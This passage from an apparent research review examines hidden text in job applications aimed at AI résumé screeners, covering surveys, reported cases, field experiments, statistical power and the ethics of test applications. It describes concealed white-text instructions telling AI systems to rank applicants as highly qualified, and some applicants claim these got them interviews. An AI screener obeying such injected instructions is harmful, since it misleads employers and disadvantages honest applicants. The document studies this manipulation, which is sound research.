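Some of the gap arises because the survey counted people and the detectors counted résumés. Someone who hid text once and then stopped counts as a "yes" in the survey but may have sent dozens of clean applications. But this can't explain much of the difference. For 41% of people to produce hidden text in only 1% of résumés, those people would have to hide it in about one application in 40. Anyone who takes the trouble to make such a file probably uses it more often than that.

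A more likely explanation is that some respondents confused hidden text with ordinary tailoring. Monster's *Application Black Box Report*, based on a February 2026 poll of 1,002 employed US workers, found that 40% usually added keywords from the job description to their résumés and another 36% sometimes did. Most of them presumably do this in plain view, but someone who added keywords to get past a filter could easily answer yes to a question about text "designed to bypass AI filters". If just over half of the people who tailor their résumés made this mistake, that would account for the whole 41%.

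Greenhouse's survey also found that 36% of US job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, a description that might cover a blurred background. Gartner (2025) asked 3,000 candidates a much narrower question, and 6% admitted to impersonating someone in an interview or having someone impersonate them. The questions are too different to compare the results directly, but they show how much a broad description can raise the number.

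The differences between industries don't match well either. In the hireEZ data, 1.26% of technology résumés in the matching set contained hidden text, close to the average for all industries. Greenhouse told Dodds that technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs had higher rates on its platform, though the overall rate there was 1%. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people hide text, and the detection rates are a better guide to what employers receive.

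The share of hiring managers who say they have caught hidden prompts, 22%, is easier to reconcile with the detection rates. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who has received 100 résumés has a 63% chance of having received at least one that does. Hidden instructions alone appear in one in 1,400 résumés, so a manager would need to have received about 350 for the chance to reach 22%. Many managers receive that many, but they would also have to notice the text.

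### Reported cases

Recruiters usually find hidden text by accident or by changing how the file looks. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, noticed an instruction to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé after he turned all the text black. The applicant, 23-year-old Tom Oliver, had got the idea from TikTok in July 2025. Taylor phoned him about it. Oliver, who did not get the job, told The Star that he saw nothing wrong with the practice.

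In a 2026 case, Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance position, according to a People Matters article citing Business Insider. The text contained instructions for AI systems to classify the applicant as highly qualified regardless of actual credentials. Lee had doubts about fairness and about trusting the applicant in a job that depends on integrity.

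Other applicants believe the trick worked. A recent graduate told the New York Times that she had applied for about 60 jobs in psychology in the spring of 2025 and got one interview. She then added hidden prompts that ChatGPT had helped her write, applied for about 30 more jobs and got six interviews. One of the employers, a medical business, hired her as a behavioural technician. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, added an instruction to his résumé and uploaded it to the job board Indeed. He got five interview invitations within days, but at least one recruiter rejected him after finding the text.

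There is no way to know how many employers would have invited the graduate without the hidden text, because nobody sent the same employers a version that left it out. If the text had no effect and her applications were otherwise alike, so many of the seven interviews would fall among the last 30 applications only about once in 200 such searches. But her applications probably differed in other ways. She sent the last 30 to different employers at a different time of year, and she may have improved the rest of her résumé or applied for jobs that suited her better. Razak's account offers even less basis for comparison, because the article does not say how many invitations he was getting before.

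Even a one-in-200 result is weak evidence when many people try the trick and only some talk about it. If 1,000 applicants added text that had no effect and had searches like the graduate's, about five would see an improvement at least as large as hers, and those five would be the most likely to post about it or speak to a reporter. Applicants who lose an interview because of hidden text often never find out. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, told The Star that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the candidate.

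In August 2026, Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* described a Reddit user who got an interview less than 24 hours after hiding an instruction in his résumé. The employment lawyer who wrote the post answered "Who knows" to the question of whether the hidden text was responsible. The instruction matches one in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, from October 2025, so the same story may have been circulating for nearly a year, or another applicant may have copied the wording.

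Industry experts disagree about whether hidden text works, even within one company. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer, said in 2024 that white text worked, though he thought it might explain only 10% or 15% of the difference between accepted and rejected résumés, according to Fortune. A year later his colleague Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had become "incredibly slim" because modern systems would find the text. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that he couldn't think of a legitimate ATS that it would fool, and that recruiters would usually see the text anyway. These are informed opinions, but ManpowerGroup has an interest in appearing hard to fool, and The Star reports that some prompts got through its system and were found only afterwards.

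## Field experiments that vary résumé text

A correspondence study could test whether hidden text wins applicants interviews, but nobody appears to have published results from one. Researchers have instead randomised things recruiters can see, such as listed skills and writing quality. A proposal from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School comes closest to a direct test.

### A job posting that only software can read

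*The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring* describes an experiment that involves applying to thousands of jobs and embedding the text of the job posting in half of the résumés, so that machines can read it but human evaluators cannot. The researchers also vary the applicants' race and gender. They want to measure how common AI hiring tools are, whether screening software favours résumés that match the posting more closely, and whether the software affects candidates from underrepresented backgrounds differently. Daniel Rock, who studies the economics of AI at Wharton, proposed the experiment, and the school's Mack Institute funded it. The public abstract is undated and only a few sentences long.

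A job posting hidden in a résumé should change callbacks only through software, whereas a name can also influence human recruiters. Job postings normally contain no instructions to a model, so the experiment tests hidden keywords and requirements, which are the more common kind of hidden text.

The abstract doesn't define a successful application or specify whether both versions go to the same opening, where one application could affect the other's chances. No trial registration, paper or results from the project appear to be public. The Wharton School's profile of Rock lists no paper on hiring algorithms, but the newest dated paper there is from 2021, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

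### AI skills on British résumés

Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, tested whether listing AI skills helps applicants for jobs that don't ask for them. In 2021 they sent 1,185 applications for entry-level UK jobs in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. They sent each company one application and randomized whether the résumé mentioned AI. The AI version had extra material in the opening statement, skills list, and education and work sections, as well as a line about an online course. Everything else stayed the same.

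Each company received only one application, so no employer could compare the two versions and become suspicious, but the estimate is less precise than one from a paired design.

Employers invited 8.75% of the applicants with AI skills to an interview and 7.28% of those without. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −1.6 to +4.6 points). The experiment therefore rules out a large average benefit, but not a benefit of about one percentage point, the amount a relevant internship added in the American experiment by Braun and colleagues.

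AI skills appeared to help more in marketing and engineering. According to the economics blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), 16% of marketing applications with AI skills led to an interview, compared with 7% of those without. In engineering the rates were 10% and 4%. The rates of any positive reply were 24% and 12% in marketing and 20% and 8% in engineering.

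The blog post advises against drawing strong conclusions from this, because when researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. Six fields and two outcomes give 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the skills made no difference) was 0.024, and a standard correction for the six fields alone raises it to 0.14. The groups were also small, with about 100 applications each, so the marketing result depends on nine extra interviews. In IT, where AI skills might seem most useful, résumés without them received ten invitations and résumés with them received five.

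Firpo and colleagues then showed the résumés to 771 people with hiring experience, to check whether recruiters might have overlooked the AI skills. About 95% remembered which résumé had them. The participants thought the skills made the applicant look technically stronger but slightly weaker socially. On average, they guessed that 31 of 50 companies had invited the applicant with AI skills and 29 the applicant without. The true rates correspond to about four of 50 in both cases. People with hiring experience can evidently be very wrong about how employers respond to a résumé, which is a reason for caution about experts' confident opinions on hidden text.

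The experiment is also a poor guide to keyword stuffing. The advertisements did not ask for AI skills, so a program that compared résumés with advertisements probably would not have raised the score for mentioning them. The added text also described a qualification, so an employer who was influenced by it was not necessarily making a mistake.

Another British experiment reached the opposite conclusion about AI skills. Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door* describes a paired design in which two 21-year-old men with the same class of degree applied for jobs, but only one had studied a module called "AI in business". Employers were significantly more likely to offer him an interview. He mentioned the module in his cover letter, whereas Firpo and colleagues put AI skills throughout the résumé. A university module may impress employers more than an online course,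 but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Neither result shows what software did with the text.

### Writing help for half a million jobseekers

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, randomised help with the writing and left the content to the applicants. They worked with an online labour market, where employers post jobs and people apply with a profile that serves as a résumé. Over five weeks in mid-2021, 480,948 people registered, and a random half received a writing assistant that underlined mistakes and suggested clearer wording. It was not generative AI, so it improved what people had written instead of writing the text for them.

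Employers hired people in the assisted group 8% more often (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). This is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with differences in percentage points. The main analysis covers only the roughly 195,000 people who finished a profile and got the platform's approval, a minority of those who registered. The assistant had no effect on approval, so this selection probably did not create the result. The assisted group did not send more applications or ask for higher pay.

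Hourly wages were 8.4% higher in the assisted group in the preprint of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* and 10% higher in the published version. The wage figure is less reliable evidence of a benefit than the hiring figure because it covers only people who found work, and the assistant may have changed who found work.

The researchers considered sending fictitious applications but rejected the idea, partly because it deceives employers and wastes their time. They would also have been able to measure only callbacks. By following real jobseekers, they could see whether employers regretted their choices. Employers privately rated workers after each contract, and the average rating was 8.84 out of 10 in the assisted group and 8.835 in the other group. The researchers estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the extra hires had been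 0.2 standard deviations worse.

This bears on the difference between manipulation and honest tailoring. Good writing may help because it makes an applicant's experience easier to understand, or because employers treat it as a sign of ability. If employers mainly treated it as a sign of ability, help from software would mislead them, and they should have been disappointed. They were not disappointed, which favours the first explanation. Employers were manipulable in the sense that their decisions changed while the applicants' qualifications did not, but there is no sign that this harmed them.

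Most of the increase in hiring probably came from employers' own judgments, because the platform's recommendation algorithms did not consider writing quality. The experiment could not show whether the extra hires came at other applicants' expense. Giving the assistant to half of the newcomers helped that half, but giving it to all of them might not help everyone, just as added text loses its advantage in a ranking when most applicants use it.

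### Recruiters who agree to take part

Employers can also cooperate with researchers. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two experiments on LLM-written cover letters, for which the researchers recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. The students wrote cover letters for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and received a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. The other group had no access to LLMs and received a guide to LinkedIn.

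Two recruiters from each company graded the applications. Their managers knew about the research but told the recruiters the exercise tested how consistently they judged applicants. ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, but the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that ChatGPT mainly improved the generic parts of the letter, while recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. The sample was small, and recruiters only stated how likely they were to invite each applicant, so ChatGPT could still have a modest effect on real invitations.

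In the second experiment, 401 recruiters rated some of the same letters and could not identify LLM assistance better than chance. When the researchers disclosed it, recruiters gave higher ratings to the best letters written without an LLM. Knowing whether an applicant used an LLM can therefore change how a recruiter judges a letter, even if the recruiter would not have noticed unaided.

Knowing about the experiment could change recruiters' behaviour too. In *The Tradeoffs of Transparency*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) registered a trial in which they tell some recruiters that they are screening applicants for an employer and others that they are part of an academic study, and randomise the applicants' gender. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) avoid deception by using incentivised résumé rating. Employers rate candidates they know are invented, and have a reason to answer honestly because the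 ratings help match them with real ones. Because people do the rating, this method can measure what recruiters think of a list of skills but not what their software does with it.

Cooperation is most useful when it gives researchers access to the software's output. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments on a recruitment platform that calculates a résumé score for each candidate. In one experiment, recruiters saw the résumé and score for every candidate, and also saw a report from an AI interview for a randomly chosen group. Recruiters who had the report chose candidates with lower résumé scores on average. The researchers did not alter any résumé text, but their result shows that a higher score does not necessarily lead to an interview when the recruiter has other information.

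Ali (2026) registered the trial *AI Integration in Hiring* in August 2026. It randomises whether an AI tool assesses CVs before recruiters review them, and whether applicants receive training in AI skills. The trial could show how using an AI tool changes who gets selected, which researchers can't learn from employers' replies alone.

The table compares these settings with the laboratory experiments on models. It has separate rows for applications from invented candidates and from real jobseekers because researchers can follow only real people into a job.

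| Setting | What researchers randomise | What they observe | Who knows of the test | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, as in Gao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues | Names or text given to a model | The model's score, ranking or decision | The researchers, though a model may detect the test | Whether the change affects that model under that prompt |
| Consenting employer or platform, as in Abbas Nejad and colleagues and *Better Together* | Applicants' writing tools, or the information recruiters receive | Recruiters' ratings or choices, and sometimes the software's score | The employer or platform, but not always the recruiters | Whether the change affects decisions in that organisation |
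| Live applications from invented candidates, as in Firpo and colleagues and the Mack Institute abstract | Résumé text, and sometimes race and gender | Employers' replies | Normally only the researchers | The average effect on replies, but not which part of the process caused it |
| Live applications from real jobseekers, as in van Inwegen and colleagues | Access to writing help | Applications, job offers, hires, wages and ratings | The platform | The effect of offering help on who gets hired, and whether employers are satisfied |

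### Tracing a callback to its cause

Experiments that send different résumés to real employers should assign the versions at random. Kickresume, a company that sells résumé tools, sent 204 applications in 2026, using each of four résumé versions 51 times. AI-written résumés tailored to each posting received positive replies 18% of the time, compared with 10% for generic ones, a difference of four replies. The company attributes the gap to tailoring "and little else", though it acknowledges that the results are not proof. It also sent the versions in phases, and one of the human-written résumés went first to the most suitable jobs.

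If the researchers assign hidden text at random, a reliable difference in callbacks shows that the text had an effect, but not that an LLM was involved. Copied keywords can also raise scores in older software. They can even work without automatic screening, if a recruiter searches the ATS for a skill and the hidden words bring up the résumé.

Older software is a realistic explanation. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen applicants. SHRM's figure for AI that reads and ranks applications is 16%. The two figures are not directly comparable, but many automated systems are probably not LLMs. A response to an injected instruction would be clearer evidence of an LLM, but none of the field experiments described here includes such an instruction.

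A recruiter who reads the extracted text may also see the hidden words. Some recruiters will reject the applicant, but others may not realise the words were hidden and may mistake a copied requirement for a real skill, in which case the text would have influenced a person.

All of these effects end up in a single number. Suppose that software uses the text in a share s of openings and that this raises the chance of a callback there by g percentage points. Suppose too that recruiters discover the text in a share d of openings, which lowers the chance there by c points. The average effect on callbacks is

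s × g − d × c.

If nobody discovers the text, a two-percentage-point increase in the callback rate could mean that the text adds ten points at 20% of openings, or four points at 50% of them. The callback rate alone can't distinguish widespread weak effects from strong effects at a few employers, so it can't measure how common screening software is. A clear increase would still be good evidence that some software had used the text.

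Differences between racial groups are just as hard to trace. Hidden text might, for example, increase the share of applications that recruiters read by ten percentage points, regardless of the applicant's name. If recruiters then call back 30% of the applicants with White-sounding names whose applications they read, and 24% of those with Black-sounding names, the text adds 3.0 percentage points to the first group's callback rate and 2.4 to the second's. The recruiters produced this difference, since the software treated both groups the same. An experiment that varies both text and names could show that hidden text helps one group more, but researchers would need other evidence to attribute the difference to the software.

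### When the text makes no difference

Equal callback rates are even harder to interpret. Many of the employers may have had no screening software to manipulate. In other cases, the software may have discarded the hidden text before any model received it, which would protect the employer only until a change of parser let the text through.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the earlier example, software raised callbacks by ten points at 20% of openings, for an average gain of two points. If recruiters discovered the text at another 10% of openings and rejected applicants who would otherwise have had a 20% chance of a callback, the average loss would also be two points. The experiment would find no average difference, even though the screeners at 20% of openings were easy to manipulate.

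The screener's score can also rise without changing the outcome. The recruiter may disagree with the software, as some did in *Better Together*, or the applicant may be too weak or too strong for a higher score to matter. Roy and colleagues could detect such changes in score because they had access to the model's output, but they can't be detected from an employer's reply or silence.

An average over many employers can hide a weakness in one vendor's product. If a vendor supplies the screening software for 10% of the openings in a study, and hidden text raises the callback rate by ten percentage points only at those openings, the average effect is one point. The experiment by Firpo and colleagues would probably have missed an effect of that size, though it would matter a great deal to people who apply to that vendor's customers. The study by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues that Smith describes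 examined how employers' reliance on the same few vendors can lead to repeated rejections of the same applicants. A weakness in one widely used product could likewise affect an honest applicant's chances at many employers.

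## Sample size and statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. They normally count an effect as detected if a difference at least as large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A live study needs a very large sample to reach that power for a difference of one or two percentage points. Experiments on models reach it easily, but their precise estimates often apply only to one model and one prompt.

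### The size of a detectable difference

When the outcome is a callback, power depends on the base callback rate, the size of the difference in callback rates and the number of applications. In a paired design, it also depends on how strongly the two results in a pair are correlated.

In the British experiment on AI skills by Firpo and colleagues, which used 1,185 unpaired applications, 7.28% of those without AI skills led to an interview. A yes-or-no outcome with that rate has a standard deviation of √(0.0728 × 0.9272), or 0.26. With about 592 applications in each group, the smallest difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was

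(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.26 × √(2/592) = 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because of the square root, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many applications.

Callback rates vary less by chance when the base rate is low, so a difference of two points is easier to detect at 8% than at 25%. But effects may also be smaller when callbacks are rare. If added text raised callbacks by a fifth, the gain would be 1.6 points at a base rate of 8% and five points at 25%. Detecting the smaller gain would take about four times as many applications.

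### McNemar's test

For paired applications, the usual method is McNemar's test. If b pairs favour one version and c pairs favour the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The 2.12-point racial gap that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-turbo came from 953 pairs that favoured the White applicant and 443 that favoured the Black applicant, out of 24,024. The test statistic is

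(510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6.

The test excludes the other 22,628 pairs because both applicants got the same answer, so these pairs don't show which name the model favoured. They affect only the size of the gap, because they count towards the total. If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, heads would come up between about 661 and 735 times in 95% of cases, far below the observed 953.

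Discordant pairs that split evenly add noise. Gemma-4-31B favoured Black applicants by a margin of 161 among 547 discordant pairs, which gives a test statistic of 46.8. The same margin among GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 discordant pairs would have given 9.1.

### How many pairs a study needs

Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson published guidance on sample sizes for matched audits in 2016 and applied it in a chapter of *Audit Studies*, edited by Gaddis (2018). In one of their cases, only the control application succeeds in 10% of pairs and only the treated application in 5%. The gap is five points, and the share of discordant pairs, D, is 0.15. The control wins two thirds of the discordant pairs, so q is 0.667. For 90% power, the number of pairs is

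[1.96 + 2 × 1.282 × √(q(1 − q))]² / [4 × (q − 0.5)² × D] = 602.4,

which rounds up to 603 pairs, or 1,206 applications. If the gap is still five points but 25% of pairs are discordant, the study needs 1,035 pairs. If 55% are discordant, it needs 2,305. The chapter describes this last case as 55% concordance, but the formula gives 2,305 only with 55% discordance.

The more strongly the two decisions in a pair are correlated, the fewer pairs are discordant. In an earlier audit that Vuolo and colleagues reanalysed, 300 employers each received one applicant with a misdemeanour arrest record and one without. Employers called back 33% of those without a record and 29% of those with one. If each employer's two decisions had been unrelated, about 43% of pairs would have been discordant. Only 22% were, because employers tended to call both applicants or neither. Pairing therefore halved the variance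 of the gap, about as much as doubling the sample would have. Even so, the discordant pairs split 39 to 27, which gives a test statistic of 1.8, so the four-point gap was not statistically significant.

Vuolo and colleagues suggest that pairing generally requires fewer applications when more than half of the pairs agree, though they note exceptions. This rule can mislead when callbacks are rare. Two unrelated employers with callback rates of 10% and 5% would give the same answer 86% of the time, mostly by ignoring both applications. In that case, pairing improves precision only if two applications to the same employer agree more than 86% of the time. Even when it doesn't improve precision, pairing halves the number of openings needed for the same number of applications.

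Studies that vary two features at once, such as résumé text and race, need more data to find out whether one changes the effect of the other. To test whether hidden text helps White applicants more than Black applicants, researchers have to compare two differences, each based on half the sample. The standard error, which measures uncertainty, is about twice as large as for the average effect of the text, so detecting an interaction as large as that average effect takes about four times as many applications. Simulations by Vuolo and colleagues show the same doubling, from a standard error of 0.13 for the effect of an arrest record in matched pairs to 0.26 for its interaction with race. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley and colleagues, 2025) provides power calculations for audits that vary several features together.

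### Clustering and multiple tests

The four pairs that Gao and colleagues created for each job posting may not be independent, because the model saw the same company, title and location in all four. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for how much such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3, and 24,024 pairs are worth about 18,500 independent ones.

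Gao and colleagues accounted for the clustering of pairs within postings in two ways. They averaged the differences within each posting and treated the average as one observation. They also resampled whole postings 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, resampling gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering hardly mattered here. Pairing had already removed any tendency of the model to score higher or lower for a particular posting. The racial gap could still vary between postings, but it apparently varied little.

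Clustering could matter more in a live study of résumé text if the text's effect depends on the employer's software. Applications to a hundred openings at companies that use the same screener do not provide a hundred independent tests of whether screeners in general can be manipulated.

Testing many models creates another problem. If none of 14 models had a racial gap and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be

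1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each model's p-value must be below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps are no longer significant under this threshold: Grok-4.1-fast's, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini-2.5-flash's, with a p-value of 0.041. For the 13 gender tests, Gao and colleagues use a threshold of 0.005, although the same calculation gives 0.0038. Gemma-4-31B's gender result (p = 0.023) is above both thresholds.

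The number of tests grows quickly in experiments on résumé text. Mu and colleagues tried 16 kinds and positions of text on 12 combinations of model and setting, for 192 comparisons. If the text had no effect, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about ten false positives.

A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would also hide many real effects. Kline and colleagues, testing 108 companies, instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among significant results, at 5%. This suits a search for employers or products that deserve a closer look, but is less suitable if a single false accusation would do serious harm.

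### Small average effects in live studies

Including employers whose software cannot respond to added text lowers the average effect in a live study. If the text raised callbacks by ten percentage points only where AI reads and ranks applications, and this were the case for 16% of openings, in line with SHRM's figure, the average effect would be 1.6 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a study of all employers would need roughly 39 times as many applications as one limited to employers with such software. Researchers usually can't tell from outside which employers use it.

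If the true effect were 1.6 points, a study like Firpo and colleagues' would produce a significant result less than one time in five, so a null result would be weak evidence against an effect of that size.

A significant result from such a small study would be misleading, because the observed difference would have to be about three points, nearly twice the true effect, to pass the threshold. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, warns that null results from underpowered studies are hard to interpret and that significant ones probably exaggerate the effect.

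The table shows the precision of several completed studies, calculated from their published counts. The margin is half the width of the 95% confidence interval.

| Study | Feature varied | Sample | Measured gap, points | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reanalysed by Vuolo and colleagues | Arrest record | 300 pairs | 4.0 | ±5.3 |
| Firpo and colleagues | AI skills | 1,185 applications | 1.5 | ±3.1 |
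| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Name | 4,870 applications | 3.2 | ±1.5 |
| Kline and colleagues | Name | 83,643 applications | 2.1 | ±0.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Name | 24,024 pairs | 2.1 | ±0.3 |

The margins for the two field experiments on names are probably somewhat too wide, because they were calculated as if all applications were unrelated. Even so, only the largest field experiment had a margin below one point, and it used more than 80,000 applications.

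### Adaptive designs

Many applications in a field experiment go to employers who would not have answered anyone. In *Adaptive Correspondence Experiments*, Avivi, Kline and colleagues (2021) examined how much researchers could save by deciding what to send next based on earlier replies. Using a statistical model fitted to an experiment that sent four applications to each of 2,305 entry-level jobs, they estimated that about 53% of the jobs had less than a 1% chance of calling back an applicant with a White-sounding name.

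They then simulated an investigator who wants to find discriminating employers and can send each job up to eight applications. The investigator starts with strong applications under White-sounding names and gives up if the first three get no reply. This happens at 72% of jobs and avoids 45% of the maximum number of applications. If an employer does reply, the investigator switches to Black-sounding names, and usually stops early if those applicants also get callbacks. The adaptive method detected about 14% of discriminating jobs with fewer than three applications per job on average, while a fixed design needed all eight to do as well.

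These savings come from a simulation and depend on a pilot study to show how callback rates and discrimination vary between jobs. The method also aims to find particular employers. If researchers drop unresponsive employers, the remaining jobs no longer represent the whole market, so a simple average over them would not estimate the average effect across the market.

A further difficulty in applying the method to résumé text is that either version, with or without the hidden text, might do better. For names, Avivi and colleagues assume that no employer prefers the Black-sounding one, so the White-sounding one is a safe way to find out whether an employer is responding to applications. If an investigator sent only plain résumés at first, an employer whose software rejects the plain résumé and accepts the altered one would appear unresponsive, even though this is the kind of employer a manipulability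 study is meant to find.

### Repeated runs of a model

This dilution doesn't occur when researchers query a model directly, and extra pairs cost little, so a null result can be informative. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had a racial gap of −0.14 points, and its discordant pairs imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +0.2. That interval rules out an average gap as large as one point under the experiment's prompt.

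Collecting more answers from a model does not always provide more evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences. In both cases, the 40 observations come from a single source, and analysing them as 40 independent participants is an error known as pseudoreplication. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) makes the same point about repeated queries in audits of the brands that models recommend.

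Roy and colleagues ran each of 210 résumés 20 times, producing 4,200 answers per model and form of assessment. If answers about the same résumé had a correlation of 0.9, the design effect would be 18.1, and the 4,200 answers would be equivalent to about 232 independent ones. The repetitions would therefore add almost nothing to what the experiment can show about other résumés. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends analysing the difference between conditions for each item, which here would mean comparing the average answers for the two versions of each résumé.

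Scores often bunch at the top or bottom of the scale, which can complicate power calculations further. *The Dice Roll Method* recommends estimating power by simulation. Researchers generate artificial data with the expected structure, including the repeated answers, then analyse it as they plan to analyse the real data and count how often they detect the effect.

The right sample size also depends on how far researchers want to generalise. Gao and colleagues have 24,024 pairs for a claim about GPT-3.5-turbo, but only 14 models, several from the same company, for a claim about how bias changes between generations. According to *GYROval*, standard methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate may have a rate of 8% to 12%.

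Baxi and colleagues face a similar limit in their experiment on added text. They cut the number of rounds from 100 to 30 when several applicants added text, because those tests cost more to run. More rounds would have made the results more precise for the IT support job, ten synthetic résumés and two models they tested, but finding out whether the effect is as large elsewhere would require more jobs, résumés and models. They caution against treating their figures as universal estimates.

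## Ethics and law of sending test applications

A live study that could detect an effect of one or two points would have to send employers thousands or tens of thousands of applications from people who do not exist. The employers would not know they were taking part. Ethics boards in several countries have come to accept this in tests for discrimination, under certain conditions. Their reasons apply less well to sending résumés written to manipulate the employer's software.

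### Why researchers deceive employers

Research ethics normally requires that people know they are being studied and agree to take part. A correspondence study can't meet this requirement, because employers who knew about the test might treat applicants more fairly than usual. *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination* (Riach and Rich, 2004) gives the standard defence. It argues that discrimination does serious harm, that no other method measures it as accurately and transparently, that people in these markets often deceive each other anyway, and that the inconvenience to employers is minimal.

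The argument that deception is common is the weakest of these, since other people's dishonesty does not excuse a researcher's. The lack of a good alternative matters more. *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) adds that hiring is not purely private, because employers advertise jobs publicly and the law forbids them to discriminate. US courts have accepted similar evidence from testers who pose as home seekers, and one court called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination".

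Researchers also try to limit the burden on each employer, usually by sending a company two or three applications and quickly turning down any interview. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, cite estimates that recruiters spend between 7 and 45 seconds on a real résumé. At 45 seconds each, the 83,643 applications in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters would have taken about 1,050 hours to read. That is less than six minutes per opening, but almost ten hours per company, because each company received hundreds of applications. These figures exclude the time employers spent trying to contact about 20,000 applicants who did not exist.

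### What employers and real applicants can lose

Politicians have long objected that testing wastes employers' time. In 1998 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued against funding the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, on the grounds that its testers made innocent businesses interview people who did not want the job.

Real applicants may also lose out. If an employer plans five interviews and offers one to a fictitious applicant, a real applicant misses an interview. Researchers can correct this by declining quickly, but only if the employer then invites the next person on the list.

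Another worry, raised by Kessler and colleagues, is that if fake résumés differ recognisably from real ones, employers may grow wary of everyone whose résumé looks similar. They cite a count of 90 correspondence studies on hiring discrimination between 2005 and 2016, many of them on the same job boards. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* warns that overusing the method might push employers towards other ways of finding workers.

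The evidence for this kind of harm is indirect. A post on a World Bank blog describes laboratory research in which deceived participants were less likely to return for another experiment, and behaved differently if they did. Most employers in a correspondence study never learn about it, so they have less reason to change their behaviour. The risk grows if the method becomes well known or a test is easy to recognise.

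### What ethics boards have decided

Ethics boards have reached different conclusions about very similar studies. In the 1990s, two Swedish teams proposed tests for ethnic discrimination in hiring. Zschirnt reports that Rolf Nygren, the law professor who reviewed them, accepted that the research might serve the public interest but recommended rejection because employers risked their reputations and money. Norwegian researchers expected the same answer and did not apply for funding. A Swedish board approved a similar test in 2006, after a new law against discrimination took effect. Norway's national committee approved one in 2009, on condition that it covered only the early stage of hiring and recorded no specific information about the people making the decisions.

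Ethics reviews of the same study design can differ by country. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (2022) describes four national teams that planned the same correspondence study of politicians in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United Kingdom. The teams received three different ethical evaluations.

In the United States, a university's ethics board may waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform participants afterwards. A board may instead decide that a study is not human-subjects research, in which case these rules do not apply. The boards at Auburn and Wisconsin–La Crosse both decided this about an experiment by Braun and colleagues. The researchers still agreed to keep the employers anonymous, along with the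 universities and companies named on the fictitious résumés.

This ruling means only that the rules on consent did not cover the experiment, perhaps because the boards regarded a callback as an organisation's act rather than information about a person. It is not an endorsement of deception, and it does not settle whether the experiment was fair to the recruiters who read the applications.

Researchers also disagree about telling employers afterwards. The British Sociological Association recommends seeking consent after covert research where possible. A German team decided against it, partly because a recruiter who appeared to have discriminated might get into trouble at work. Zschirnt concluded in 2016 that a careful correspondence test does not violate research ethics, but *Research ethics in correspondence testing* (Zschirnt, 2019) makes the more cautious claim that such a test can meet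 "most of" the requirements in social science guidelines.

### What manipulated text adds

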